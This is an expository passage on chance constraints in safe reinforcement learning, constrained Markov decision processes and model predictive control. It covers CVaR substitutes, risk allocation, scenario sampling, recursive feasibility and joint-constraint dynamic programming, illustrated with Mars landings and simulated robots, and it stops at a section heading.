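# Chance constraints in safe reinforcement learning, Markov decision processes and model predictive control

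## Stating a safety requirement as a probability

A chance constraint requires a system to stay safe with at least a stated probability. For example, as the rovers Spirit and Opportunity approached Mars in the winter of 2003–04, ground operators decided whether to correct each spacecraft's course by comparing the estimated probability of a safe landing with a fixed threshold, 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, cite these thresholds to illustrate how engineers commonly state a limit on risk. If δ is the tolerated probability of an unsafe event, the thresholds correspond to δ = 0.09 for Spirit and δ = 0.04 for Opportunity.

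*Mars Exploration Rovers Landing Dispersion Analysis*, by the mission's navigators Knocke, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, explains how the probabilities were calculated. Engineers sorted the ground around each target into terrain types. For each type, they multiplied the probability of landing there by the probability that such a landing would stay within the spacecraft's design limits, then added up the products. The second probability was 97.6% on the plains at Spirit's site and was set to zero in areas marked "not survivable". Before Spirit's last course correction, the total was between 38% and 47%, largely because one of those areas lay very near the centre of the predicted landing zone. After the correction it was 97%, and Opportunity's final figure was 99%. The threshold was only one of several factors in the decision. The calculation assumed that hardware and software would work as designed,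 so the totals excluded the risk that either would fail.

### Policies, costs and the origin of the idea

The standard model of repeated decisions under uncertainty is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system is in some state, the controller chooses an action, and the system moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing the action from the current state and sometimes also from earlier states and actions. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run. The same policy can produce many trajectories because the next state is random. Each step also earns a reward, and reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high expected total reward.

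Nothing in that objective keeps the policy safe. The usual remedy is to attach a cost to undesirable states or actions and to require that the expected total cost stay below a limit d:

E[C] ≤ d, where C is the total cost of a trajectory.

An MDP with this extra requirement is a constrained MDP (CMDP). *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety constraint and lists this one among the most popular. Much of its appeal is that costs add up over the steps exactly as rewards do. A designer can therefore subtract λ times the cost from the reward at every step and solve an ordinary MDP, then raise or lower λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, until the constraint holds.

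A chance-constrained MDP (CCMDP) limits a probability instead of an average. The idea is older than reinforcement learning. Abraham Charnes and William Cooper set it out in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959), after working with their colleague Symonds on heating oil for Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had to schedule production and storage for demand that depended on the weather. *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972) reports that the first model treated the weather as an opponent in a game who foresees every plan and picks the worst reply, which was too pessimistic. The company's stated policy of meeting all demand was too ambitious, because some winters could produce more demand than its resources could meet, and a few already had. The planners needed "a rule which was to hold almost all, but not all, the time".

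### What counts as a violation, and over how long

Papers on chance constraints deal with two kinds of unsafe event. In one, the system enters a forbidden state, as when a drone hits a wall:

P(the state is unsafe at some step of the run) ≤ δ.

In the other, the total cost of the run exceeds a budget:

P(C > d) ≤ δ.

Limiting the probability that a run enters an unsafe state is a special case of limiting the probability that its total cost exceeds a budget. If each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1, all other steps have a cost of 0, and the budget is zero, then a run exceeds its budget exactly when it enters an unsafe state.

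A probability is the expected value of an indicator that equals 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, so a chance constraint also limits an expectation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses this to write both kinds of constraint in a single form. But the indicator applies to the trajectory as a whole. A second visit to an unsafe state raises a sum of step costs but leaves the indicator at 1. Ono and colleagues say that existing CMDP methods do not apply directly because the constraint lacks this additive structure. It becomes additive only if the state also records whether a violation has already happened.

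The period that δ covers matters as much as its value. A stage-wise chance constraint limits the probability of a violation at each time step, whereas a joint chance constraint limits the probability of any violation during the whole run. Suppose a controller is "99% safe" in the stage-wise sense and has a 1% chance of violation at each of 50 steps. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one violation during the run is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%.

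Independence is rarely a safe assumption, because a vehicle that is too close to a wall now will probably still be too close a moment later. Boole's inequality holds without it. By this inequality, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, here 50 × 1% = 50%. The true probability can be anywhere from 1%, if the violations always happen together, to 50%, if no run contains more than one.

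A designer can also use the inequality to turn a joint requirement into stage-wise ones. Limiting the risk to 0.1% at each of 50 steps keeps the joint risk to at most 5%. If the steps are independent, the actual joint risk is 4.88%, so the stage-wise limits are only slightly stricter than necessary. Ono and colleagues note that under independence the gap is of the order of δ². The gap is larger when violations persist. A robot that enters a forbidden zone in 1% of runs and stays there for ten steps has a joint risk of 1%, but its step risks add up to 10%.

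Charnes and colleagues already distinguished individual from joint constraints, and Miller and Wagner worked out the mathematics of some joint cases in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965). For a robot or a spacecraft, people usually mean the joint version, because a crash at any step ruins the whole run.

### Three policies under three constraints

Besides the expected cost and the probability of a violation, a safety requirement can limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost over the worst δ share of outcomes. The three limits can give sharply different results, for example when the budget is d = 10, δ = 0.05, and the same limit of 10 applies to both the mean and the CVaR.

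| Policy | Total cost of a run | Mean cost | P(C > 10) | CVaR, worst 5% | Which constraints allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 with probability 0.96, 300 with probability 0.04 | 12 | 0.04 | 240 | chance constraint only |
| B | 8 with probability 0.9, 12 with probability 0.1 | 8.4 | 0.10 | 12 | expected cost only |
| C | always 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | all three |

Policy A has a disaster in one run out of 25, but it satisfies the chance constraint because 4% is below 5%. Policy B violates the constraint because it overshoots the budget too often, even though it never overshoots by more than 2. The size of the overshoot doesn't affect the violation probability, which would still be 4% for policy A if the 300 were 30,000.

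The expected-cost limit only narrowly rules out policy A. If the disaster were 240 instead of 300, the mean would fall to 9.6 and the policy would pass both the expected-cost limit and the chance constraint. Only the CVaR, at 192, would still rule it out. Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SteinGate*, use the term "expectation myopia" for this weakness of averages, which lets a policy offset rare catastrophes with many safe runs.

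An expected-cost guarantee that holds "with high probability" is easy to misread as a guarantee about individual runs. *SteinGate* targets the upper tail of the cost itself, but in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) the probability applies to the learning process. With high probability, every policy chosen during training has an expected cost within the limit, though the paper states that an individual trajectory may still exceed it. A user who needs 95% of runs to stay within the limit therefore needs a probability over runs, which a high-probability bound on the expected cost does not provide.

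The CVaR figures in the table follow from a formula:

CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(C − t, 0)] / δ }.

For policy A, t = 0 gives 0 + 12/0.05 = 240, and any other t gives more. We can check this by averaging directly. The worst 5% of policy A's runs are the 4% with a cost of 300 and another 1% with zero cost, so their average cost is 0.04 × 300 / 0.05 = 240. The best t is 12 for policy B and 9 for policy C.

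Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) derived the formula for losses on financial portfolios in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, assuming a loss distribution without jumps. They later extended the theory to discrete distributions like those in the table, in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*. A minimising t is the value at risk, the smallest level that the cost exceeds with probability at most δ. A chance constraint requires this level to be at most d. For policy A the value at risk is 0, which doesn't show how large the costs are in the 4% of runs that exceed it. In practice, one can estimate the expectation by simulating many trajectories and averaging max(C − t, 0) over them, then minimise the formula over t.

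### Two safe substitutes

The CVaR is never below the value at risk, so a policy with CVaR ≤ d also satisfies the chance constraint. The proof is short. If CVaR ≤ d, then some t satisfies

t + E[max(C − t, 0)] / δ ≤ d.

Suppose t < d. Rearranging gives E[max(C − t, 0)] ≤ δ(d − t). In every run with C > d, max(C − t, 0) is larger than d − t, so its expectation is at least (d − t) × P(C > d). Dividing both sides by d − t gives P(C > d) ≤ δ. The only other possibility is t = d, in which case the expectation must be zero, so the cost never exceeds d.

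Fixing t = 0, instead of searching for the best t, gives a cruder test. For a non-negative cost the condition becomes E[C]/δ ≤ d, or

E[C] ≤ δd.

The same condition follows from Markov's inequality, P(C > d) ≤ E[C]/d. It is convenient because any CMDP algorithm can enforce it by lowering the limit on expected cost from d to δd. In the example, the new limit is 0.5. Policy C never exceeds the budget, but it fails the condition because its mean of 9 is 18 times the new limit. Markov's inequality uses only the mean, and a policy with a mean of 9 can exceed 10 in almost nine runs out of ten. To pass, a policy must have a cost near zero in nearly all runs. One that passes has a cost of 0 with probability 0.96 and 11 with probability 0.04.

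For unsafe states, Boole's inequality leads to the same kind of substitute. If the cost is the number of steps spent in an unsafe state, the probability that it is at least 1 cannot exceed its mean, so it is enough to keep the expected number of unsafe steps below δ. Ono and colleagues base their dynamic programming method on this substitute, and Wachi and colleagues use it to show that an additive constraint can replace a joint one. Mestres and colleagues point out that a suitable cumulative-cost constraint implies the probabilistic one, but the two are not equivalent, and a policy trained under the substitute gets less reward than the real requirement would allow.

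### Why the exact constraint is hard to handle

Designers accept these losses because the exact constraint is hard to compute with. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) give two reasons in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*. First, simulation may be the only way to check whether a decision satisfies the constraint, and it takes a lot of computation when δ is small. Second, the set of permitted decisions may be non-convex, so a weighted average of two permitted decisions may not be permitted. Convexity helps an optimiser because every local optimum of a convex problem is also a global one.

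A chance constraint can make the permitted set non-convex even when each safety requirement is a linear inequality. For example, a controller chooses a number x before it knows the wind. With probability 0.04 a gust comes from the left, and safety requires x ≥ 1. With probability 0.04 a gust comes from the right, and safety requires x ≤ −1. Otherwise every x is safe. With δ = 0.05, x = 1 and x = −1 are both acceptable, since each fails in only one of the gusts. Their midpoint x = 0 fails in both, for a total risk of 0.08, so the permitted set consists of two separate pieces. The chance constraint lets the controller choose which gust to ignore, and choices of this kind make the optimisation combinatorial.

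Nemirovski and Shapiro replace the exact constraint with a convex one that is at least as strict. The violation probability is the expectation of a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the safety boundary. They bound this step from above with a convex, non-decreasing function whose scale can vary. The tightest such bound comes from a function that is zero up to a point and then rises linearly, and the resulting constraint is exactly CVaR ≤ d. CVaR is therefore the least conservative substitute within this family, though other constructions may be tighter in particular problems.

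The gust example also shows that a convex CVaR constraint can rule out every decision, even when the original chance constraint allows many. The shortfall of x is 1 − x in the left gust and 1 + x in the right one, and the new constraint requires the CVaR of this shortfall to be at most zero. Left and right are interchangeable, so if the new constraint allowed some x, it would also allow −x and, by convexity, their midpoint 0. But x = 0 violates even the original constraint, which is looser, so the CVaR constraint allows no x at all.

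The exact constraint stays manageable in some cases, such as a linear constraint whose coefficients follow a normal distribution, for δ below one half. When the coefficients are instead spread uniformly over a box, the permitted set is convex but the probability itself is hard to compute accurately, so convexity of the set is not sufficient. Nemirovski (2012), in *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints*, describes chance-constrained problems as computationally intractable in general. The CVaR constraint is convex only if the cost is a convex function of the decision for every outcome of the uncertainty, which is not the case when the decision is the weights of a neural network. For a learned policy, CVaR ≤ d still implies the chance constraint, but the optimiser may settle on a poor local solution.

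### Choosing a constraint

When violations are reversible and their costs add up, as with wear or energy use, an expected-cost constraint is a reasonable choice. Over thousands of runs, the average cost per run will be close to the expected cost, and the algorithms are mature. If the price of repairing each violation is known, it can be added to the objective instead. Operations researchers call this stochastic programming with recourse. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* compares it with chance constraints, which it judges "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". This criticism is strong where repair is possible, but weaker where nobody can name the price, as with the loss of a rover. Any penalty for failure would then be arbitrary, and Ono and colleagues observe that stakeholders usually want an explicit limit on the probability of failure instead.

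A chance constraint does not account for how severe a violation is, but this does little harm when the violation is catastrophic, such as a spacecraft crash. Chemingui and colleagues argue that whether a run exceeds its safety budget matters more than by how much, so they cap the recorded cost at the budget. For catastrophic violations, the constraint should be joint, and δ should reflect how often the system will run. At δ = 0.001 per run, a fleet that makes 1,000 independent runs has a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. Requiring δ = 0 avoids this calculation but is often impossible to satisfy, as the oil company found. Where it is possible, Wachi and colleagues warn that the stricter constraint usually lowers the reward.

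CVaR is the natural choice when violations differ greatly in severity and that severity can be measured. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025), an agent can exceed a safe speed by a little or a lot, whereas a navigation violation either occurs or does not. If the outcome of a whole run is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, its CVaR is min(p/δ, 1), which contains no more information than p. Designers can sometimes recover degrees of severity by assigning a cost to near misses. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) limits the CVaR of a cost that begins to accrue before the robot collides, which encourages the robot to keep a margin.

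A system can have several of these constraints at once. For example, a delivery robot might have a joint chance constraint on collisions with people, a CVaR limit on excess speed, and a limit on average battery wear.

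## Enforcing the probability in model predictive control

In model predictive control (MPC), the controller measures the current state, uses a model to predict how the system would respond to different sequences of actions over a short horizon, and finds the sequence that best meets its objective while keeping the predictions within limits. It applies only the first action of that sequence, then measures and plans again. Engineers use MPC in refineries, power systems and drones.

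The predictions are never exact. If their errors are symmetric, a plan whose predicted output lies on a limit has a 50% chance of exceeding it. The controller therefore needs a safety margin, and a chance constraint determines how large the margin must be.

### From a probability to a margin

Schwarm and Nikolaou (1999), in *Chance Constrained Model Predictive Control*, worked out the margin for a chemical process with an uncertain model. They write the output i steps ahead as

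yᵢ = y₀ + sᵀxᵢ,

where y₀ is the current measurement, xᵢ collects the past and planned changes to the inputs, and s contains the coefficients that describe how strongly the output responds to them. Engineers estimate s from data. Schwarm and Nikolaou treat it as normally distributed with mean s̄ and covariance matrix P. A weighted sum of jointly normal variables is also normal, so yᵢ has

mean mᵢ = y₀ + s̄ᵀxᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ = √(xᵢᵀPxᵢ).

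The chance constraint requires P(yᵢ ≤ y_max) ≥ 1 − δ. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns this into a statement about a standard normal variable, which holds exactly when

mᵢ + Kσᵢ ≤ y_max.

Here K is the normal quantile, the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − δ. It is 1.645 for 95% safety and 2.326 for 99%. The constraint no longer contains a probability, so an ordinary optimiser can handle it.

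The constraint is also convex for safety levels of at least 50%. The mean is a linear function of the planned inputs, and the standard deviation is convex because it is the length of a vector that depends linearly on them. Multiplying the standard deviation by K preserves convexity as long as K is not negative. K is negative for safety levels below 50%, so the argument does not apply there.

The margin Kσᵢ depends on the plan because errors in the coefficients multiply the inputs. Suppose one coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.1. A planned change of 2 units then gives the output a standard deviation of 0.2 and needs a margin of 0.47 at 99% safety. A change of 10 units needs a margin of 2.33. Lowering the limit by a fixed amount therefore makes the margin either larger than necessary for small changes or too small for large ones.

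Schwarm and Nikolaou tested the method on a simulated high-purity distillation column with two inputs and two outputs. They identified three models of the column from 200, 500 and 1,000 noisy data points. Each controller had to lower the column's top temperature while keeping its bottom temperature above a bound, with an allowed violation probability of 1%. Standard MPC, which constrains only the mean prediction, violated the bound often and by a wide margin, even with a very large penalty on violations. The chance-constrained controller prevented the violations. Tightening the bound by a fixed amount failed to prevent them even when the controller's bound was moved all the way to the target temperature, and moving it further would have kept the column from reaching the target.

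The results are plots of individual closed-loop runs, with no violation rate over repeated runs, so they cannot confirm the 1%. The controller could also relax its constraints, for a penalty, when they were too tight to satisfy, and it assumed that future disturbances would stay at their current estimated value. The 1% describes the designer's uncertainty about a column's true coefficients, which don't change from run to run, so a column whose coefficients lie in that 1% could break the bound repeatedly.

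### Dividing the risk among the steps

When the uncertainty comes from an additive disturbance such as wind, its spread does not depend on the planned inputs, so the designer can calculate the margins in advance. Suppose the limit is 10 and the prediction has a standard deviation of 1 at every step. A 99% stage-wise constraint lowers the limit for the mean to 10 − 2.33 = 7.67. For a joint 95% constraint over 50 steps, Boole's inequality allows each step a risk of 0.1% if the risk is split equally. The quantile is then 3.09, and the limit for the mean falls to 6.91.

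Splitting the risk equally is rarely the best choice. *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2008) gives the example of a racing driver who wants to finish quickly with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight, so a good driver takes nearly all the risk at the corners.

Their algorithm starts from equal shares and repeats three steps:

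1. Compute the margins for the current shares and find the best plan.
2. Wherever the plan stays clear of the tightened limit, reduce that step's share towards the risk that the plan actually runs there.
3. Divide the freed risk equally among the steps where the plan touches the limit, which loosens those limits.

The plan never gets worse, because the algorithm tightens only limits that the plan was not touching. Suppose that in the example above only 5 of the 50 steps come near the limit, and the mean stays at 5 or below in the other 45. Those 45 steps together carry a risk of about 0.001%, so the algorithm can allow almost 1% for each of the 5 steps near the limit, which raises their limit from 6.91 back to 7.67.

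In *Iterative Risk Allocation* (2008), Ono and Williams proved that finding the best shares is a convex problem for linear systems with normal disturbances if the cost is convex and the total risk is at most 50%. Their algorithm can still stop before it reaches the best shares. They tested it in simulations of an underwater vehicle that had to stay close to the floor of Monterey Bay, with a 5% risk of collision over 20 steps. They report much less conservative plans than an earlier method that bounded the errors with an ellipsoid, and much faster planning than a method based on samples. Risk allocation does not remove the slack in Boole's inequality.

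### Replacing the distribution with samples

In Calafiore and Campi's scenario approach, the controller draws N random disturbance sequences, each covering the whole horizon, and looks for a plan that satisfies the constraints in all of them. The approach does not assume that disturbances are normally distributed. It also does not need Boole's inequality, because sampling complete sequences makes the constraint joint.

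A plan that survives N samples may still fail on the next one, so N has to be large enough. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, use the bound

N ≥ (2/δ) × (ln(1/β) + d),

where d is the number of variables that the optimiser chooses and β is the accepted probability that the samples turn out so unrepresentative that the plan breaks the chance constraint. For 98% safety, β = 10⁻⁶ and a plan of 11 inputs, this gives 100 × (13.82 + 11), or 2,482 samples. The distribution does not appear in the formula. The guarantee does require a convex optimisation problem and independent samples from the true distribution, and the number of samples grows in proportion to 1/δ. At 99.9% safety the same plan needs almost 50,000.

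For a linear system, each sample shifts a given linear limit by some amount, and a plan that satisfies the limit under the largest shift satisfies it under all of them. The controller can therefore keep only the largest shift for each limit, so the samples make the optimisation problem no larger than in ordinary MPC.

### When the next problem has no solution

All these methods concern a single plan, but an MPC controller solves a new problem at every step. A strong gust may push the system to a state from which no plan satisfies the chance constraint, so the optimiser finds no solution. A controller is recursively feasible if a solution at the first step ensures that one exists at every later step.

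If the disturbances have a known bound, the designer can add constraints that ensure recursive feasibility, meaning that the controller still has a solution at the next step after even the worst disturbance. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026) points out that a chance constraint isn't enough for this, because it covers only a share of the possible disturbances. The paper describes recursive feasibility as generally unattainable when the noise is unbounded, as in a normal distribution.

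Indirect feedback, which Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger introduced in 2020, avoids this problem. The controller splits the state into a nominal part, which follows the model without noise, and an error, which a fixed feedback rule keeps small. It plans for the nominal part and never resets it to the measured state. The plan does not affect the error, so the designer can compute margins for every future step before the run begins. A solution then always exists, because the controller can drop the first action of the previous plan and append one that keeps the nominal state in a safe terminal region. Gusts cannot make this plan infeasible because they do not enter the nominal model.

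In *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025) object that such a controller checks its constraints at a fictitious state. A driver who already has a flat tyre isn't helped by a calculation, made before the journey, that a puncture was unlikely. They also argue that the method is inconsistent, since it can reject a state at the start of a run but accept the same state later. Their controller plans from the measured state. When no plan satisfies the constraints, it enlarges the permitted region by the smallest factor that makes a plan possible, and the cost function penalises the enlargement. They prove that the expected need for enlargement vanishes over time.

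The disagreement is partly about which probability matters. Indirect feedback controls the risk calculated before the run, which an operator needs to predict the failure rate of a fleet. It still uses the measurement in the feedback rule and the cost. Fiacchini and colleagues control the risk given the current state, which is more useful for deciding what to do after a gust, but their guarantee applies to the enlarged region. If the controller has to relax a limit of 10 by a factor of 1.2, the 95% probability is that of staying below 12.

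### From predicted to realised risk

Even if every problem has a solution, the probability in the constraint need not match the frequency of violations. *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (2026) proves a bound on the risk over one prediction horizon, provided the controller carries out the whole plan. But an MPC controller carries out only the first step before replanning, and each new plan has its own risk allowance. Over a long run these allowances add up, as stage-wise risks do.

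Wang and Gros instead constrain the probability of staying safe over the whole mission. Their horizon always extends to the end of the mission, so it shortens as the mission proceeds. At each step, the controller calculates the probability of staying safe for the rest of the mission under the old plan. It may adopt a new plan only if the new plan's probability is at least as high, or lower by no more than a small agreed factor.

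Suppose the old plan started with a 95% chance of finishing safely. Halfway through an unlucky run, that chance may be only 70%. The new plan then has to match 70%, not 95%. This is enough because the old plan's chance is above 95% in luckier runs, and its average over all runs, counting failed runs as zero, is still 95%. The rule also ensures that a feasible plan always exists, since the old plan satisfies it.

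In Wang and Gros's simulation of an 11-step mission, the first plan had to be 98% safe, and each of the ten later plans could reduce the remaining probability by 1%. The whole mission therefore had to be at least 0.98 × 0.99¹⁰ = 88.6% safe. Over 100,000 simulated missions, the controller achieved 99.88%. It used only about a hundredth of the permitted risk, which Wang and Gros attribute to the conservative sample-size bound. The sampling also weakens the feasibility argument, because the old plan satisfies the exact probability constraint but can fail on one of the newly drawn samples.

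### When the assumed distribution is wrong

A normal quantile gives the wrong margin if the disturbances are not normal. The safest correction uses only their mean and variance. It replaces the quantile with √((1 − δ)/δ), the smallest value that suffices for every distribution with that mean and variance. At 99% safety, this value is 9.95 instead of 2.33. In the worked example, it would lower the limit from 10 to 0.05.

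Recorded disturbances allow a much smaller margin. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (Vogel, Carron and colleagues, 2025) combines them with indirect feedback. The method scores each recorded run by its largest error at any step, relative to the typical spread at that step, and picks a threshold from the ranked scores. With 500 runs and δ = 0.1, the threshold is the 451st smallest score, and a new run from the same distribution stays below it with probability at least 90%. Because the score covers a whole run, the guarantee holds jointly over all its steps, and the disturbances within a run may be correlated.

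Vogel and colleagues tested this on a simulated inverted pendulum over 100 steps. For comparison, they calculated margins from the mean and variance with Boole's inequality, which came to about 49 standard deviations. With the new margins, 99% of 1,000 runs satisfied the constraints, compared with the required 90%. About 92% of the error trajectories stayed below the threshold, so the threshold was only slightly conservative. The remaining caution came from the task, in which the pendulum settled away from its limits and a large error often violated no constraint. The 90% is an average over possible sets of recorded runs as well as over new runs, so the probability of satisfying the constraints can be lower with an unlucky set.

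Records do not help if conditions change after the engineers collect them. The method in *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* (Sun, Cescon and colleagues, 2026) guards against every distribution whose mean and covariance lie within a chosen distance of the assumed ones. The extra margin is proportional to that distance, and the designer can compute it before the run. The guarantee limits the CVaR of each constraint at each step, and therefore the probability of violating it.

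In simulation, a quadrotor flew into the corner between a wall and the floor, with a steady wind that the model did not include. In one test, the version without the extra margin violated a constraint in up to 14% of runs at a single step, compared with 0.45% for the new controller, whose control cost was 17% higher. The permitted risk was 20%, so the baseline satisfied the chance constraint but violated the stricter CVaR limit. A controller given the true mean and covariance of the disturbance met that limit at only 1% extra cost, so most of the 17% increase came from uncertainty about the wind. The proof assumes that disturbances at different steps are independent, so it covers a steady wind, which shifts the mean, but not gusts that last for several steps.

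Both guarantees apply to linear systems. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) proves recursive feasibility and safety with probability 1 − δ for nonlinear systems. It assumes a bound on how far the real state can deviate from the noise-free prediction, and a loose bound makes the controller conservative.

### Safety over an unlimited time

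No controller can guarantee a high probability of staying safe forever under persistent unbounded noise. Cinquemani, Agarwal and colleagues (2009), in *On convex problems in chance-constrained stochastic model predictive control*, note that the state of a linear system with such noise eventually leaves any bounded region with probability one under any policy. If the chance of a violation is at least 0.1% at every step, the chance of completing 10,000 steps without one is below 0.005%.

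A joint constraint needs a finite mission, such as one flight or one year of operation. For a plant that runs indefinitely, a stage-wise constraint can hold at every step, as in Sun and colleagues' guarantee, but the operator has to accept occasional violations.

### Keeping a learning policy safe

Chance-constrained MPC can also supervise a policy that is still learning, when it needs to try out actions that may be dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues, 2021) places a "safety guide" between the policy and the system. The policy is a neural network that outputs a normal distribution over actions. The guide replaces this with the closest normal distribution that keeps the predicted probability of an unsafe state below δ at each step of the horizon. The same limit applies to the probability that the state ends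 the horizon outside a region where the system can remain safe indefinitely. The system draws its action from the corrected distribution. If the policy's distribution already meets these constraints, the guide leaves it unchanged.

With a guide alone, training would do little to make the policy itself safe, since the guide would correct every mistake. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. They prove that a policy that maximises the penalised reward needs no corrections in the states it visits, so the designer can remove the guide after training and save its computing time. The proof assumes that the network can represent any policy and that training finds the maximum, which gradient methods do not ensure.

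During training, the expected number of unsafe states in T steps is guaranteed to be at most δT. The experiment used δ = 0.01 and a million steps, so the bound permits 10,000 unsafe states. For one episode of 250 steps it permits 2.5, which does not limit the probability that the episode includes an unsafe state. The simulated quadrotor had to hover near the ground without touching it or tilting too far, and it had no violations in the million steps. Pfrommer and colleagues had shrunk the safe region slightly to give the guide room to recover from mistakes. After training, the policy also completed full episodes without the guide. The paper reports only the best five of ten training runs, so the results do not show how often training fails.

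The guide also needs a known linear model without noise, and the test used a simulator that matched this model exactly. The only randomness in its chance constraint comes from the policy's choice of action. The constraint would need a further margin to account for wind or an error in the model.

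## Computing a policy when the transition probabilities are known

An MPC controller chooses its next action while the system is running. If the system is an MDP with known transition probabilities, a designer can instead compute the whole policy beforehand and store it as a table of actions, so even a slow onboard computer can look up the next one. The standard method is dynamic programming, which starts at the last step and works backwards. For each state, it picks the action that minimises the cost of the current step plus the expected cost from the next state onwards.

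This works because costs add up, so the best action depends only on where the system is now. A joint chance constraint removes that property. Suppose two robots are at the same spot at the same time, and one of them has already hit a wall. The undamaged robot still has to avoid walls. The other has failed whatever it does next, so its best action is the lowest-cost one. The best action therefore depends on more than the robot's current position.

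### Counting unsafe steps

Ono and colleagues use Boole's inequality to limit the expected number of unsafe steps instead of the joint risk. Because this number is a sum over steps, they can add a price λ to the cost of every unsafe step and use ordinary dynamic programming:

J_N(x) = g_N(x) + λ I(x)

J_k(x) = min over u of { g_k(x, u) + λ I(x) + E[J_{k+1}(x′)] }

Here g is the cost, u the action and x′ the next state. I(x) is 1 if x is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and J_k(x) is the lowest expected total from step k onwards.

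Raising λ never increases the expected number of unsafe steps. The algorithm therefore keeps one value of λ that is too low to satisfy the constraint and one that is high enough, and narrows the gap between them. Each trial value takes one full pass of dynamic programming, and the search usually needs 10 to 30 trials. The algorithm then returns the policy for the higher value.

Their largest test simulated a spacecraft landing on Mars in three stages. The spacecraft could shift its predicted landing point by up to 3 km, then 20 m and finally 6 m, with a random error after each correction. The map covered a real 2 km square of Martian terrain at 1 m resolution, which gives four million states per stage. The objective was to minimize the distance a rover would then have to drive to visit a set number of science targets. Over 40 runs with randomly placed targets and δ = 0.1%, the computation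 took 188 seconds and 16 trials on average.

In one example, a limit of δ = 1% gave an expected drive of 638 m. Tightening the limit to 0.1% moved the landing point to ground with fewer obstacles and lengthened the expected drive to 645 m. The risk at the new site was only 0.016%, about a sixth of what the constraint allowed. The best landing point jumps from one site to the other when λ passes about 800, so no value of λ gives a risk in between. The unused allowance mattered little here, because the paper's error bound shows that the expected drive was less than 0.7 m longer than the optimum.

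To measure how conservative the method is, Ono and colleagues planned a 50-step path between obstacles and simulated each policy 10,000 times. For δ = 10%, the expected number of unsafe steps was 0.087 and 8.05% of runs failed. For δ = 1%, the figures were 0.0095 and 0.81%. For δ = 0.1%, they were 0.0009 and 0.06%, though the failure rate is based on only about six failures. Boole's inequality accounts only for the gap between the expected number of unsafe steps and the failure rate. The remaining gap, between δ and the expected number of unsafe steps, comes from jumps in risk and the tolerance of the search.

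### Recording whether the run is still safe

Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, solve the problem without Boole's inequality. They add a flag b to the state, which is 1 while the run is safe and 0 from the first violation onwards. The policy can then treat the two robots differently, and the expected final value of b is exactly the probability of a safe run. The recursion becomes

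J_N(x, b) = g_N(x) − λb

J_k(x, b) = min over u of { g_k(x, u) + E[J_{k+1}(x′, b′)] },

where b′ equals b if x′ is safe and 0 otherwise. Subtracting λ from the cost of a safe run has the same effect as adding λ once to the cost of a failed run, however long that run stays unsafe.

The flag adds little computation. After a violation, the best policy is the one that minimizes cost. It doesn't depend on λ, so the computer needs to find it only once. Each new λ then requires a pass over only the safe states, and Schmid and colleagues report that their method is slightly faster than the older one. For a limit on total cost, the state can record the remaining budget instead of a flag. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) extends this approach to unknown transition probabilities.

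The search for λ works by bisection: try the middle of the interval, compute the resulting risk and keep the half that contains the answer. The risk can still jump past δ, as it did in the Mars example. Suppose the policy for the lower λ has risk r₁, which is above δ, and the policy for the higher λ has risk r₂, which is below it. Before the run starts, the controller picks the safer policy with probability

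p = (r₁ − δ) / (r₁ − r₂)

and the cheaper one otherwise. The overall risk is then exactly δ. If the two policies fail in 8% and 2% of runs and δ is 5%, the controller picks each of them half the time.

The optimum never requires mixing more than two policies. We can plot each policy as a point, with its risk on one axis and its expected cost on the other. Mixing two policies gives the points on the line segment between them, so the best trade-offs form the lower edge of the convex hull of all the points. Each point on that edge is either a single policy or a mixture of two that are optimal for the same λ. Bisection approaches the optimum quickly because each step halves the bound on the remaining error.

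The 5% in the example is an average over the coin toss. Once the controller has picked a policy, the risk of that run is either 8% or 2%. Schmid and colleagues say their formulation suits tasks that restart many times from the same initial state. An operator with a single spacecraft may prefer to use the safer policy alone and accept a higher expected cost.

### How much the approximation loses

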